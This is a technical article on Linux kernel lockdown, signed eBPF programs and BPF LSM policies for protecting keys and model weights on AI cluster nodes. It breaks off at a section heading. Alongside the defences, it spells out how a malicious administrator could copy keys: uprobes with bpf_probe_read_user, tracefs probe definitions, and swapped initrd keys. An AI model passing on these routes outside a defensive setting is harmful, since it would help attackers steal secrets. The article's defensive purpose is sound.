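Lockdown was added in Linux 5.4 (2019) as a Linux Security Module (LSM). The kernel keeps an ordered list of reasons for refusing an operation, such as "use of kprobes" or "/proc/kcore access". The integrity reasons come first, followed by a marker, then the confidentiality reasons and a second marker. The module stores the current lockdown level as one of these markers. Lockdown applies only where kernel code checks with the module before a sensitive operation. The code passes the matching reason to the module, which refuses the operation if that reason comes before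 the stored marker.

### Setting the level

An operator can build a level into the kernel, set it with the boot parameter lockdown=, or write it to /sys/kernel/security/lockdown on a running machine. The function that changes the level accepts only a stricter one, so root can move from integrity to confidentiality but not back. Integrity also blocks the usual ways of writing to kernel memory, so root can't use them to overwrite the stored level, though an attacker with a kernel exploit could still overwrite it.

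If the operator sets the lockdown level only with a boot parameter, a malicious administrator can delete the parameter and restart the node. According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, any lsm= boot parameter must also include lockdown, so the administrator could leave it out of that list instead. Building the level into the kernel, with the option that starts lockdown early regardless of the list, prevents both. Secure Boot then makes it harder to start a different kernel.

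Many distributions turn on lockdown's integrity level automatically when a machine uses Secure Boot, as Debian's copy of the manual page describes. The standard kernel does not, and the current upstream page no longer mentions this behaviour. An operator who builds a kernel from the standard source should therefore check the level in /sys/kernel/security/lockdown.

An older version of the page, *kernel lockdown.7*, also says that pressing SysRq+x on a directly attached keyboard could lift lockdown if the kernel had that feature. Operators of old distribution kernels should check for it, since some servers' remote-management hardware can imitate a keyboard.

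### How the eBPF checks changed

Kernel developers disagreed early on about how far lockdown should restrict eBPF. Garrett (2018), in *Kernel lockdown for secure boot*, quotes a suggestion by Starovoitov that the verifier should refuse bpf_probe_read in lockdown mode and leave the rest of eBPF alone. This would add no runtime overhead and would avoid disrupting Android developers, who had replaced a network-accounting module with eBPF programs.

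A June 2019 draft by Howells listed three helpers as ways to read kernel memory: bpf_probe_read, bpf_probe_write_user and bpf_trace_printk. Borkmann noted that bpf_probe_write_user can write only to user memory. He also suggested putting one check in the underlying function that copies kernel memory, so that developers would not have to watch for new callers. Garrett replied that some callers did not need restricting, such as the kernel's function tracer, which as far as he could tell could not leak anything interesting.

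The lockdown patch that Howells and Garrett settled on in August added a check only to bpf_probe_read and bpf_probe_read_str. Its stated purpose was to stop eBPF programs from leaking private keys in kernel memory. In Linux 5.4 the check also protected process memory, because bpf_probe_read was then the main helper for reading both kernel and user addresses.

That protection lasted for one release. When Borkmann split the helper for Linux 5.5, he kept the lockdown check in the old combined helper and in the new one for reading kernel memory, but the new one for reading user memory had no check. He does not discuss lockdown in his description of the change.

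The remaining checks ran every time a program called a helper. This caused trouble once SELinux began making its own lockdown decisions, because it applied its rules to the current process. If a web server's system call triggered a tracing program, SELinux checked whether the web server could read kernel memory, although the web server had nothing to do with the tracing.

Each refusal also produced an audit message. On one Fedora machine, the message queue grew past two million despite a limit of 64, and the machine ran out of memory. Some tools that measure scheduling delays could freeze the kernel because their programs ran while the scheduler held a lock, and the audit system needed the same lock to wake the process that writes its log.

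In 2021, Borkmann's *bpf, lockdown, audit* fixed these problems by moving the check to program loading, much as Starovoitov had proposed three years earlier. The check now applies to whoever loads the program and runs only once, so raising the lockdown level later does not affect programs already running. An operator who wants confidentiality should set it at boot, before any tracing agent starts.

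Later that year, Borkmann made bpf_probe_write_user unavailable at the integrity level. The helper was originally meant for experiments, and eBPF had since gained better ways to redirect network connections, which is what the helper's example program did. He also pointed out that people could abuse it. In the code, the line directly after the new check offers bpf_probe_read_user and has no check of its own.

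### No check on user reads

The current code for choosing helpers confirms the gap. Before giving a tracing program a read helper, the kernel checks for CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. If the helper reads kernel memory, the kernel also checks lockdown and refuses the helper at the confidentiality level. It supplies bpf_probe_read_user, bpf_copy_from_user and bpf_copy_from_user_task without checking lockdown. The function that later copies the bytes for bpf_probe_read_user doesn't check lockdown either.

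Kernel developers have known about this gap since at least 2020, when Carvalho de Melo (2020) asked in *BPF LOCKDOWN*, his slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, why the kernel-read helpers had a lockdown check and the user-read helper did not. He suggested restricting helpers when in doubt and opening them up as developers came to understand their uses. Developers have not followed that advice for user reads, and two years later they added bpf_copy_from_user_task without a lockdown check.

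Lockdown also misses some kernel reads, the kind of gap Borkmann warned about in 2019. Two of the dynptr kfuncs that Yatsenko (2025) added read kernel memory without a lockdown check. Gui's patch would have added the check, but it was rejected. The later requirement for CAP_PERFMON applies regardless of the lockdown level.

Another kfunc, bpf_rdonly_cast, lets a program treat a number as a read-only pointer. Starovoitov (2025), in *Merge branch 'bpf-allow-void-cast-using-bpf_rdonly_cast'*, accepted a change that lets programs use it to read individual bytes and integers in place of bpf_probe_read_kernel. The change adds no lockdown check, and the verifier does not check the bounds of these reads because a bad address yields zero instead of a crash. In one test, the verifier accepts a program whose loop could step through a billion integers.

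An operator who relies on lockdown's confidentiality level should test it on the kernel in use. With the level set, an eBPF test program for each kernel-read function should fail to load. If one loads and returns kernel data, the level does not protect kernel memory from eBPF on that machine.

### Each channel at each level

In this table, "allowed" means that lockdown does not interfere. The process still needs the usual capabilities and file permissions.

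| Channel | Lockdown off | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF reads of user memory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| eBPF reads of kernel memory | Allowed | Allowed | Helpers blocked, some kfuncs possibly not |
| Kprobe events, through tracefs or perf | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Uprobes through perf | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uprobes through tracefs | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
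| Other use of tracefs | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Perf samples of user stacks and registers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Perf samples of registers at the moment of interruption | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| /dev/mem | Usually device memory only | Blocked | Blocked |
| /proc/kcore | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Perf has two entries because lockdown blocks only one of its options, the one that records register values when an interrupt arrives. The interrupt can arrive while the kernel is running, so those registers may contain kernel data. The options that copy a program's stack and user registers cannot expose kernel data this way, and the kernel allows them at both lockdown levels.

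The entry for /dev/mem with lockdown off reflects a build option, set in most distribution kernels, that keeps root from reading ordinary RAM through that file. /proc/kcore presents kernel memory in the format of a crash dump. It includes the direct map, so at the integrity level root can read nearly all of the machine's memory through it, including the pages of every process.

Published descriptions can mislead about which lockdown level restricts which feature. The manual page lists BPF and kprobes among the features lockdown restricts but does not separate the integrity and confidentiality levels, so a reader might expect integrity to block them. Linux Magazine's *Securing the Linux kernel with lockdown mode* puts /dev/mem and debugfs, a file system for driver diagnostics, under confidentiality, but the kernel's own list puts both under integrity.

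### What an attacker loses at confidentiality

Lockdown leaves this gap because it is designed to separate root from the kernel, and ordinary processes are on root's side of that boundary. No lockdown reason covers ptrace, process_vm_readv or /proc/PID/mem, so even at the strictest level root can read a process through those interfaces without kernel tracing. Adding a lockdown check only to bpf_probe_read_user would therefore not protect process memory from root.

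It could still help against a compromised agent that has CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON but not the privilege to use those other interfaces. The check on bpf_probe_write_user is a precedent, since that helper also affects only user memory. The main objection is that tracing tools use the user-read helpers for ordinary data such as file names, and a check tied to the machine-wide lockdown level would block them for every tool at once.

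Losing kernel reads is only a small obstacle to an attacker who wants process memory. On a node at the confidentiality level, a malicious administrator who wants the key from a loading program can open a uprobe through perf on the library function that receives the key and attach an eBPF program that copies it with bpf_probe_read_user. None of these steps involves a lockdown check. If the target is not running at the time, bpf_copy_from_user_task can read its memory without the direct map.

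Confidentiality mode matters more when the kernel holds the key, as it does with kernel disk encryption. If the gaps that still allow kernel memory reads are closed, an attacker cannot copy the key through the tracing channels in the table. An attacker with root can still read the decrypted files, but would have to move the weights off the node, which is much easier to notice than copying a key.

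A key can also be exposed on its way into the kernel. If an ordinary program fetches the key and passes it to the kernel, the key is briefly in that program's memory, where an eBPF program that is already loaded can read it. Linux's trusted keys avoid this because ordinary programs handle only the encrypted form, which the kernel typically has a security chip, the TPM, decrypt. An operator who relies on lockdown's confidentiality mode to protect a disk key should use trusted keys or something similar.

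### What stops working

| Software | At integrity | At confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and network drivers from outside the kernel | Load only with a valid signature | Same |
| Crash dumps through kdump | Work with a signed capture kernel | Same |
| Debuggers that inspect the live kernel through /proc/kcore | Work | Stop working |
| Tools that write to processor control registers or directly to PCI devices | Stop working | Stop working |
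| bpftrace | Works | Refuses to run |
| Agents that use kprobes or kernel-read helpers | Work | Lose those functions or fail to start |
| Tools that use tracefs, such as trace-cmd | Work | Stop working |
| Ordinary perf profiling | Works | Mostly works |

On an AI cluster, the main work in using lockdown's integrity mode is usually signing drivers. Operators often install Nvidia's GPU driver and vendors' network drivers separately from the kernel, and some systems rebuild them on each node after a kernel update. With lockdown on, the kernel rejects an unsigned module even if the operator has not otherwise required signatures. The manual page lists one exception, for files that IMA, the kernel's file-checking system, has approved.

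Operators should build and sign drivers on a separate server and send only the finished modules to the nodes. If each node signs the drivers it builds, the private signing key is on the node, and root could use it to sign a malicious module, load it and read any memory on the machine.

Lockdown also requires a valid signature on the second kernel that the kdump service keeps ready to save memory after a crash. The older system call for loading that kernel stops working because it cannot check signatures. The dump may contain keys and weights from every process that was running, so the operator must also protect the saved file. Filtering out user pages before saving the dump removes most of that data.

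Integrity mode also stops some tools that tune processors or update network card firmware, because they write directly to the hardware. The operator may need a vendor's signed driver for these jobs, or may have to do them before the node enters service. Tracing mostly still works, except for programs that use bpf_probe_write_user and tools that depend on debugfs.

Confidentiality mode disables many defensive tools. Tetragon's kprobe policies cannot attach, and security programs that use bpf_probe_read_kernel to read process details from kernel structures do not load. A small malicious program that uses only uprobes and reads of user memory still works. An operator could rewrite some monitoring to use other attachment points and typed kernel pointers, but would need to test it before relying on it.

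Garrett considered confidentiality mode too restrictive for general-purpose distributions and recommended that they use only integrity mode. He thought that people who needed confidentiality mode probably knew it already and could enable it themselves. He also suggested letting SELinux exempt approved tracing programs from the confidentiality restrictions, but kernel developers removed SELinux's lockdown support in 2021. For the long term, he preferred marking the memory that holds secrets and protecting only that. He had tried this for ordinary programs and found it hard.

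An AI cluster is more specialised than the systems Garrett had in mind, and its operator can know in advance which tools each node needs. Integrity mode is worth its drawbacks on nearly every node, because without it root can load an unsigned module that disables any other control in the kernel. Confidentiality mode makes sense on a node that keeps its keys in the kernel and doesn't need kprobes. If the loading program holds the key instead, confidentiality mode would disable much of the monitoring without making the key any harder to read.

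## Signed eBPF programs

Capabilities and lockdown restrict eBPF by program type and by helper. Neither distinguishes a profiler from a program that copies keys, because the two programs may need the same privileges and call the same helpers. Since version 6.18, Linux can also check an eBPF program's signature when a process loads it. If the operator adds a policy that rejects unsigned programs, an attacker who takes over a tracing agent can load only programs that a trusted developer has signed.

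### Why signing the file does not work

A signature on an ordinary file works because the user receives the same bytes that the developer signed. An eBPF program changes on its way into the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing*, the kernel and a user-space library called libbpf rewrite it in several ways:

- **Map references:** The program refers to each map by a file descriptor, a number that the kernel assigns when a process creates the map. It can differ on every run.
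- **Field offsets:** The position of a field in a kernel data structure varies between kernels, so libbpf corrects it for the running one.
- **Kernel functions and variables:** References to these become identifiers or addresses in the running kernel.
- **Global variables:** These become maps, which libbpf creates and fills during loading.

Suppose a monitor reads a process's ID from the kernel's record of that process. The ID might be 2,400 bytes into the record on one kernel and 2,464 bytes into it on another. The developer compiles the program once, and libbpf inserts the right offset on each node. This changes the instructions, so a signature over the original ones no longer matches. The developer can't sign the corrected version in advance because it depends on the node's kernel.

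Kernel modules also need adjusting for the machine they run on, but the kernel does that itself and can check the signature first. With eBPF, much of this adjustment happens in user space, before the program reaches the kernel.

### The signed loader

Kernel developers solved this by moving the work into a second eBPF program, the loader, and signing that. The loader is a fixed sequence of calls that create maps, adjust the real programs and load them. It has no field offsets or kernel addresses of its own, and it refers to its map by position in a list, so its bytes are the same on every kernel. Alden (2025) traces the idea to 2021 in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, when Starovoitov introduced the light skeleton format.

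The loader's map, called the metadata map, holds the real programs as data, along with the initial values of global variables and the instructions for adjusting each program. None of these bytes change between the build server and the node.

Two properties protect the metadata map until the loader uses it. The map is exclusive, so only a program with a particular SHA-256 hash may use it, and it is frozen, so user space can no longer write to it. The loader can still write to the map and stores the descriptors of the maps it creates there.

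On current kernels, a signed load has these steps:

1. On a build server, the developer runs bpftool, the standard eBPF command-line tool. It generates the loader and the metadata and signs them together.
2. On the node, the agent creates the metadata map, ties it to the loader's hash, fills it and freezes it.
3. The agent asks the kernel to load the loader. It passes the signature and names a keyring, which is a set of public keys that the kernel holds.
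4. The kernel confirms that the map is exclusive, frozen and a plain array. It then appends the map's contents to the loader's instructions and checks the signature over the result.
5. The LSMs allow or refuse the load.
6. The verifier checks the loader as it would any other program.
7. The agent runs the loader, which adjusts and loads the real programs. The verifier checks each of those too.

If I is the loader's instructions, D is the metadata and ‖ means that one follows the other, the developer signs

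I ‖ D.

The loader's requests in the last step come from inside the kernel and carry no signature, so the kernel records the real programs as unsigned. A policy that requires signatures has to exempt them, relying on the check on the loader.

A developer can also sign a very simple program directly, without a loader. But a signed program can use only the maps its signature covers, which rules out the ring buffers and ordinary maps that carry data to user space. Nearly every useful tracing program therefore needs the loader. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the instructions and metadata together are limited to about 16 MiB.

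### The loader that checked its own payload

In Linux 6.18, the signature covered only the loader's instructions. The design in Singh (2025), in *[PATCH v3 00/12] Signed BPF programs* protected the metadata with a chain of hashes. The build tool calculated the metadata's SHA-256 hash, H(D), and wrote it into the loader as four 64-bit constants. The loader's first instructions compared these constants with the hash that the kernel had calculated for the map, and the loader stopped if they differed.

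An attacker who altered the metadata would change its hash, and altering the constants to match would break the signature. This protects the metadata as long as the loader compares the two. But the loader did so only after the kernel had finished checking the signature and the LSMs had made their decision.

### Who should check the payload

Blaise Boscaccy, a kernel developer, had worked for some time on a version in which the kernel itself checked the loader and its maps. Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, supported him. Moore worried that an LSM could record a load as successful before the loader discovered that its payload was wrong. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, said more generally that an LSM needs every integrity condition checked by the time the kernel consults it.

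Alden reports that Singh asked several times which security policy needed this. An operator who wanted only signed programs could already block all others, and the signed loader would reject a bad payload. Moore had no single use in mind and thought users should be able to write their own policies. Starovoitov compared the loader to a self-extracting zip archive, whose signature covers the code that unpacks it. He added that signing kernel modules or eBPF programs is pointless without a trusted build system. In October 2025 he rejected Boscaccy's patches.

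Singh's argument is strong when the operator generates its own loaders with the standard tools, because a tampered payload never runs and the worst result is a misleading log entry. It is weaker when the loader comes from somebody else. As Bottomley explained, a person who receives a finished loader and map to sign must disassemble the loader to tell whether it checks the map. A dishonest supplier could omit the check, obtain the operator's signature and swap in a different payload later. This matters on an AI cluster because many operators get their tracing agents from outside suppliers.

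Boscaccy (2026), in *[v6 00/10] Reintroduce Hornet LSM*, also warned of a possible implementation flaw in which the kernel keeps a hash calculated before the map was frozen, which would let an altered map pass the loader's check. Kernel developers hardened the loader for Linux 7.2. According to *Changes in test_signed_loader_map.c*, they also added 19 tests, including one to check that the kernel hashes only frozen maps.

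### The refusal of Hornet

After the rejection, Boscaccy revived Hornet, a separate LSM he had first proposed in spring 2025. It verified the loader together with the hashes of its maps, and left the handling of unsigned programs to other modules. By June 2026 it was in linux-next, the tree where developers test changes meant for the next release.

On 2 June, Torvalds asked for its removal and wrote, "I'm not ever going to pull it". The BPF developers had rejected it, and it was now causing merge problems. He also said that the security layer was subservient to the code it checks.

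Moore (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, answered that Hornet did not change the BPF code, worked alongside the existing signatures and could be switched off. He acknowledged that it called an internal BPF function to get a map's hash, but said that parts of the networking code used BPF internals much more extensively.

In his reply in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, Torvalds (2026) said he was not competent to choose between two designs for a hash chain and had to rely on the maintainers. Three maintainers had objected and suggested alternatives, and he had not seen the LSM developers try any. He allowed that he could later be convinced that the BPF developers were wrong.

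He also argued that an LSM does not need the result of the signature check, since a program with a bad signature does not load. This was correct for the loader, but the dispute was about the payload, which the kernel had not yet checked.

### The July 2026 rework

In May, Singh had proposed a compromise in which the loader would call a kernel function to check its metadata. Bottomley thought this made the signer's task manageable, because the signer could run the loader in a sandbox and see whether it made the call.

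Borkmann's design went further and removed the check from the loader. In Borkmann (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next v3 0/6] Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, he called the old chain of hashes sound but accepted that the kernel itself had never verified the metadata. Under the new design, the kernel checks the instructions and metadata together before it calls the LSMs, as in the steps above. Anyone can also check the signature offline with ordinary cryptographic tools, without analysing the loader's code.

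The final patch, Borkmann (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next v6 2/8] bpf*, notes that Boscaccy had proposed covering the loader and its maps with one signature. The patch also meets the BPF maintainers' conditions by using one signature scheme, adding no new user-space interface, and requiring no LSM to access BPF's internals.

The last disagreement was about where to put the LSM hook. Borkmann moved the existing hook after the signature check, and Moore objected. On 6 July, Moore (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next v4 3/9] bpf*, offered to drop his objection if Borkmann combined the patch with another that postponed a large memory allocation until after the hook. The final patch makes both changes. The kernel now allocates at most about 90 KB before the LSMs decide, so refusing a program wastes little memory.

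Developers applied the rework to the BPF development tree on 8 July, according to *[PATCH bpf-next v6 0/8] Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026). Torvalds had merged the BPF changes for Linux 7.2 three weeks earlier. Those changes hardened the old loader but did not include the rework. The first release with the rework is therefore Linux 7.3, which came out on 18 October 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, 2026).

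The two versions are incompatible. Loaders made with the older tools need regenerating for 7.3, and an older kernel will reject the new signatures because it checks them against the instructions alone. During an upgrade, an operator needs both builds of each signed agent.

### Keyrings and who can add keys

The process that loads a program also chooses which keyring the kernel checks the signature against. The keyrings differ mainly in who controls them.

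| Keyring | Who can add a key | What else its keys can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Whoever builds the kernel | Kernel modules and more |
| Secondary | Root, if a key the kernel already trusts has signed the new one | Usually kernel modules and more |
| Platform | Whoever controls the machine's Secure Boot keys | Other kernels that the running one may start |
| Caller-supplied | The process that loads the program | Nothing |
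| BPF | Startup code, early in each boot | Nothing |

A caller-supplied keyring gives almost no protection by itself. An attacker who controls an agent can generate a key, add it to the agent's session keyring and use it to sign a malicious program. The kernel will then record the signature as valid. Bottomley raised this problem in the discussion of *[PATCH 11/12] bpftool*. Singh replied that an LSM can reject keyrings it doesn't trust, and that session keyrings are useful for programs generated on the node.

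By contrast, the keys in the system keyrings in the first three rows are trusted for too much. If an operator adds a profiling supplier's key to the secondary keyring, that supplier can usually sign kernel modules too, and a module can do anything on the machine. Replacing a key in these keyrings also requires building a new kernel or signing the new key with an existing one.

To fill the gap, Borkmann proposed a keyring used only for eBPF programs, in a patch series dated 28 August 2026 by syzbot. Torvalds merged it on 23 October, during the merge window for Linux 7.4, so Linux 7.3 does not have it and 7.4 should be the first release that does.

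By default, the kernel seals the BPF keyring while it is empty, so nobody can add a key during that boot. To use the keyring, an operator sets the boot parameter bpf.keyring_unsealed=1. The initrd, a small temporary file system that prepares the machine before the main system starts, can then add keys. It must then restrict the keyring to prevent further additions until the next boot. The kernel ignores the keyring until it contains a key and is restricted, so an attacker gains nothing from an incomplete set-up.

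Root can still remove keys from the restricted keyring. This stops signed programs from loading but does not let an attacker's program load. The initrd can also prevent removal by dropping the permissions that allow it.

The same boot parameter makes the kernel refuse caller-supplied keyrings. It does not affect the system keyrings, so a policy meant to accept only the BPF keyring has to reject the system keyrings itself.

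A malicious administrator can bypass the restriction by putting another key in the initrd and rebooting the node. Secure Boot may not prevent this, because many systems check the kernel's signature but not the initrd's. The operator can block this attack by combining the kernel, initrd and boot parameters into one signed file, known as a unified kernel image, and keeping the private key off the node.

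Signing is harder for agents that generate programs on the node, such as Cilium and bpftrace, because no build server can sign those programs beforehand. bpftrace compiles each script when an engineer runs it. In a discussion of Singh's patches, one developer suggested letting trusted executables load unsigned programs. A stricter alternative was to give each generator its own key, derived from an identity such as the machine's certificate.

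With either option, an attacker who takes over the generator can load any program. The second option also depends on a keyring supplied by the caller, which the kernel refuses on a node set up for the BPF keyring. Agents with a fixed set of programs are safer on nodes that hold weights.

Borkmann also documented signing with ML-DSA, a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, as an alternative to the older RSA.

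### What a valid signature leaves open

The kernel does not require signatures, so unsigned programs load as they did before. For each program, the kernel records whether it is unsigned or verified, along with the type of keyring, and leaves it to an LSM to act on that verdict. According to the Linux kernel documentation, no LSM included in the kernel does so yet. Upgrading to 7.3 and signing every agent therefore does not block unsigned programs until the operator adds a policy, for example with BPF LSM.

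If the policy accepts only programs signed with the operator's own key, an attacker with CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON can no longer load a program written to copy keys, though they have other options. The kernel also rejects the program before the verifier's main work begins, so the attacker can't exploit most verifier bugs.

| What the attacker tries | Does the policy stop it? |
|---|---|
| Loading a new program | Yes |
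| Altering a signed program before it loads | Yes |
| Signing a program with a new key | Yes |
| Loading an old signed version with a known flaw | No, while its key is still in the keyring |
| Giving a signed profiler a different address to read | No |
| Attaching a signed program to a different function | No |
| Creating a kprobe or uprobe through tracefs | No |
| Sampling stacks and registers with perf | No |
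| Reading memory with ptrace or process_vm_readv | No |

A signature proves who produced a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is harmless. For example, a signed profiler might take an address from a map, read that address in a chosen process and return the bytes. This can be legitimate, because profilers for languages such as Python have to follow pointers whose positions vary between versions, and user space often supplies those positions through a map. But an attacker who controls the user-space agent can write the address of a key into the same map, and the profiler will return the key while its signature remains valid.

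The hardening in Linux 7.2 closed a related gap. Some of the tests added with it check that the signed loader ignores map sizes and initial values supplied by the agent, so the agent can't change a program's starting configuration. The agent can still write to ordinary maps afterwards.

Whoever signs a tracing program should check where each address comes from and what data leaves the kernel. A profiler that returns only function addresses is much less useful to an attacker than one that returns raw memory, even if both read the same pages.

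The choice of function is harder to control. With kprobes and uprobes, user space chooses the attachment point after the program has loaded, so the signature doesn't cover it. For example, a program might be signed to record the text that a file-opening function receives through its first argument. If it were attached to a library function whose first argument points to a key, it would copy bytes from the start of the key until it reached a zero byte, and a random 32-byte key usually has none.

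The signature also does not cover an agent's user-space code. If an attacker tampers with an agent's update, the operator's policy will block altered eBPF programs but not an altered executable that misuses the original ones. The operator has to verify the executable separately, for instance by checking the signature on its container image.

Tracefs probes and perf samples matter most here because they involve no eBPF program, so there is no signature check. For signing to protect keys, the operator must also block tracefs, limit perf and use lockdown's integrity mode to keep out unsigned kernel modules.

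Singh hoped that signing would eventually let unprivileged users load vetted programs, so that an agent could run without CAP_BPF or CAP_SYS_ADMIN. For now, a process that loads a signed program still needs all the usual capabilities.

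## Enforcing a tracing policy with BPF LSM

Linux 7.3 records whether each eBPF program has a valid signature, but it loads unsigned programs unless a security module refuses them. With BPF LSM, an operator can write an eBPF program that refuses them, and can restrict perf, tracefs and ptrace in the same way. BPF LSM has been in the kernel since Linux 5.7, and some operators already use it on large fleets. *shirudo*, a slide deck by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki for the 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, cites Cloudflare's use of it against CopyFail, a kernel vulnerability from May 2026. Cloudflare needed 26 to 30 hours to protect its whole fleet this way.

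### Attaching a program to a hook

For each LSM hook, BPF LSM adds an empty function to the kernel that normally returns 0. An eBPF program attached to the hook runs when the kernel reaches the hook, and it receives the hook's arguments. The example program in the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) attaches to the hook for changing memory permissions. If the memory belongs to the process's heap, the program returns −EPERM ("operation not permitted") and the change fails. If it returns 0, the operation continues.

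A BPF LSM program that returns 0 cannot override a refusal by the ordinary permission checks or another LSM. The kernel stops at the first refusal, so if SELinux comes earlier in the module list and refuses an operation, the BPF LSM program does not run and cannot log the attempt.

An operator can also attach a program to a single control group (cgroup), which the kernel uses to group the processes of a service or container. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that the return values are reversed for these programs, so 0 refuses and 1 allows. A machine-wide policy moved to a cgroup without changing these values will allow what it should block.

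BPF LSM needs a kernel built with CONFIG_BPF_LSM and with type information about its data structures. The name "bpf" must also be in the list of active LSMs, which the operator sets when building the kernel or with the lsm= boot parameter. The parameter replaces the whole list, so it must repeat the modules already in use. If "bpf" is missing, a policy program can load and attach without error but never run. Operators should therefore check that /sys/kernel/security/lsm lists "bpf" and confirm that a forbidden operation fails.

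### What a policy can check at each hook

| Hook | When it runs | What the policy can check | What it cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| bpf_prog_load | On each request to load an eBPF program | Caller, program type, signature verdict, keyring | Which addresses the program will read |
| bpf | On each bpf system call | Caller and command, such as creating a map | Data that the request only points to |
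| perf_event_open | When a process opens a perf event | Caller, and whether it wants whole-machine, kernel or raw tracepoint data | Whether samples will include stacks |
| perf_event_alloc | After the kernel has set up the event | Caller and the event's full settings | What the sampled stacks will contain |
| ptrace_access_check | Before ptrace, process_vm_readv or /proc/PID/mem gives access | Caller, target and kind of access | Which addresses the caller will read |
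| file_open | When a process opens any file, including one in tracefs | Caller, file, and whether it is for writing | The probe definition the caller will write |

The kernel calls no LSM hook when a probe or eBPF program reads memory, so a policy can control who sets up tracing but not what each read copies.

eBPF Docs lists bpf_probe_read_user and bpf_copy_from_user_task among the helpers available to LSM programs, so a rule meant to block programs that read memory must cover LSM programs as well as kprobe programs. A policy could also scan a program's instructions for calls to these helpers, but it would find them in legitimate profilers too.

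Many requests are hard to check at the bpf hook because they contain pointers. When an agent writes an address into a map, the request holds only a pointer to the new value in the agent's memory. The policy could follow the pointer, but another thread could change the value after the check. A process can also map some kinds of eBPF map into its memory and update them without a system call. An attacker who gives a signed profiler the address of a key can therefore get past this hook.

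Google's *perf_event*, a 2019 change for Android, added the perf hooks. The kernel first calls the perf_event_open hook before it has copied in the caller's description of the event, so a policy cannot yet distinguish a cycle counter from a stack sample. The settings are complete by the time the kernel calls perf_event_alloc, and there a policy can allow counters while refusing events that copy user stacks or registers. The policy should exempt the copies of events that the kernel makes when a monitored process starts a child, because refusing one can prevent the child from starting.

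Tracefs has no hook of its own, so a policy has to use the general hook for opening files. It should identify tracefs by file system type, since root can mount it under another path. Another hook runs on each write, but it receives the file and not the text being written, so the policy cannot allow a harmless probe definition and refuse one that reads a key.

### A policy with three rules

Suppose a node needs only one tracing tool, a signed profiler that runs as a service. The operator could start with this policy:

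1. Load an eBPF program only if it has a valid signature that the kernel checked against a listed key.
2. Open a perf event only for a process in the profiler's service.
3. Record every decision and send the record to another machine.

The Linux kernel documentation includes a sample program that implements most of the first and third rules. It keeps the serial numbers of approved keys in a map. The kernel assigns new numbers at each boot, so a startup program has to fill in the map. A process that loads a program may name either a single key or a keyring, and the kernel records the serial number of whichever it named. If the operator lists a keyring in the map, anyone who can add keys to that keyring can sign programs for the node. With the BPF keyring in Linux 7.4, the policy can simply accept only that keyring.

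The first rule has to exempt loads that come from inside the kernel, because a signed loader installs its programs that way. The exemption would also cover an unsigned loader that was already on the node when the policy started, and an attacker could later use that loader to install any program. The policy therefore has to start before any other eBPF program.

For the second rule, the policy can compare the caller's cgroup with the profiler's. This is enough against a compromised agent in another container, but root can move a process into the profiler's cgroup. A stronger rule checks the caller's executable. eBPF Docs lists functions that let LSM programs find a process's executable file and get its fs-verity digest, a hash that the kernel uses to detect changes to a read-only file. The digest does not cover libraries that root makes the profiler load, so a statically linked profiler is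 safer. The policy must also stop root from taking over the running profiler with ptrace.

The sample's log has a fixed size of 65,536 bytes. Each record takes 32 bytes with its header, so the log holds about

65,536 ÷ 32 = 2,048 records

if the program that reads it stops. After that, the sample keeps making decisions without recording them. Root could stop the logging program, fill the log with refused requests and then act unrecorded. The operator can instead have the policy refuse any load that it cannot record, but then a crashed logger also prevents the profiler from starting. The sample's records also leave out the calling process and its user, which an investigator would want.

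### Three attempts to trace

A signed profiler first submits its signed loader to the kernel. The policy allows and records this load because the signature is valid and the key is on the list. The loader then installs the program that reads memory by sampling stacks. This second program never appears in the log, because the sample policy allows loads from inside the kernel before it reaches its logging code. The documentation's other example uses a later hook, bpf_prog, which runs once a program has fully loaded and has an ID, but it also misses the sampling program because it skips programs that the kernel treats as unsigned. To log what the loader installs, the operator has to remove these exceptions from the logging code but keep the exemption that lets the programs load.

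The profiler next opens a perf event on each core. The kernel calls the perf hook at least twice for each event, once for opening it and once for whole-machine access, so a node with 128 cores produces at least 256 records. The profiler then samples stacks for as long as it runs, and this sampling adds no more records.

Suppose an administrator logs in as root and starts bpftrace to copy a key from a library function. Root has every capability, but the program has no signature, so the policy returns −EPERM and bpftrace fails. Running perf from the same shell also fails because the shell is outside the profiler's service.

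Both refusals appear in the log, but a refusal alone does not show an attack. Many eBPF tools load tiny unsigned programs at startup to find out which features the kernel supports, and the policy refuses those too. The log also omits some more suspicious attempts, because the kernel rejects a program with an invalid signature before calling the bpf_prog_load hook. The operator can catch these attempts by also recording load requests at the bpf hook.

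**A uprobe through tracefs.** The administrator now writes a line to the tracefs file uprobe_events to place a probe on the same library function and record 32 bytes from the address in one of its arguments. This uses neither an eBPF program nor a perf event, so the policy does nothing and the log stays empty while the key appears in the trace buffer.

The policy therefore needs another rule that stops processes from opening kprobe_events, uprobe_events and dynamic_events for writing. The rule must cover dynamic_events because it accepts the same definitions as the other two. Blocking all writes to tracefs would be simpler, but it would break programs such as rasdaemon, which uses tracefs to collect hardware error reports. Some tracing agents, including recent versions of OBI, also create their probes through tracefs. If the operator exempts such an agent, anyone who controls it can define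 any probe.

The administrator could still read the key with process_vm_readv, so the operator should also use ptrace_access_check to stop other processes from attaching to the loading program. The policy should also cover ptrace_traceme, the separate hook for when a process asks its parent to trace it.

Costanzo (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of eBPF Security Risks in the Linux Kernel*, tested custom BPF LSM programs on virtual machines against exploits for flaws in eBPF. The programs blocked and logged an attempt to gain root privileges and another to crash the kernel. This is good evidence that BPF LSM can enforce a narrow rule, but neither exploit resembled a privileged tool reading memory as it was designed to.

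### Protecting the policy from root

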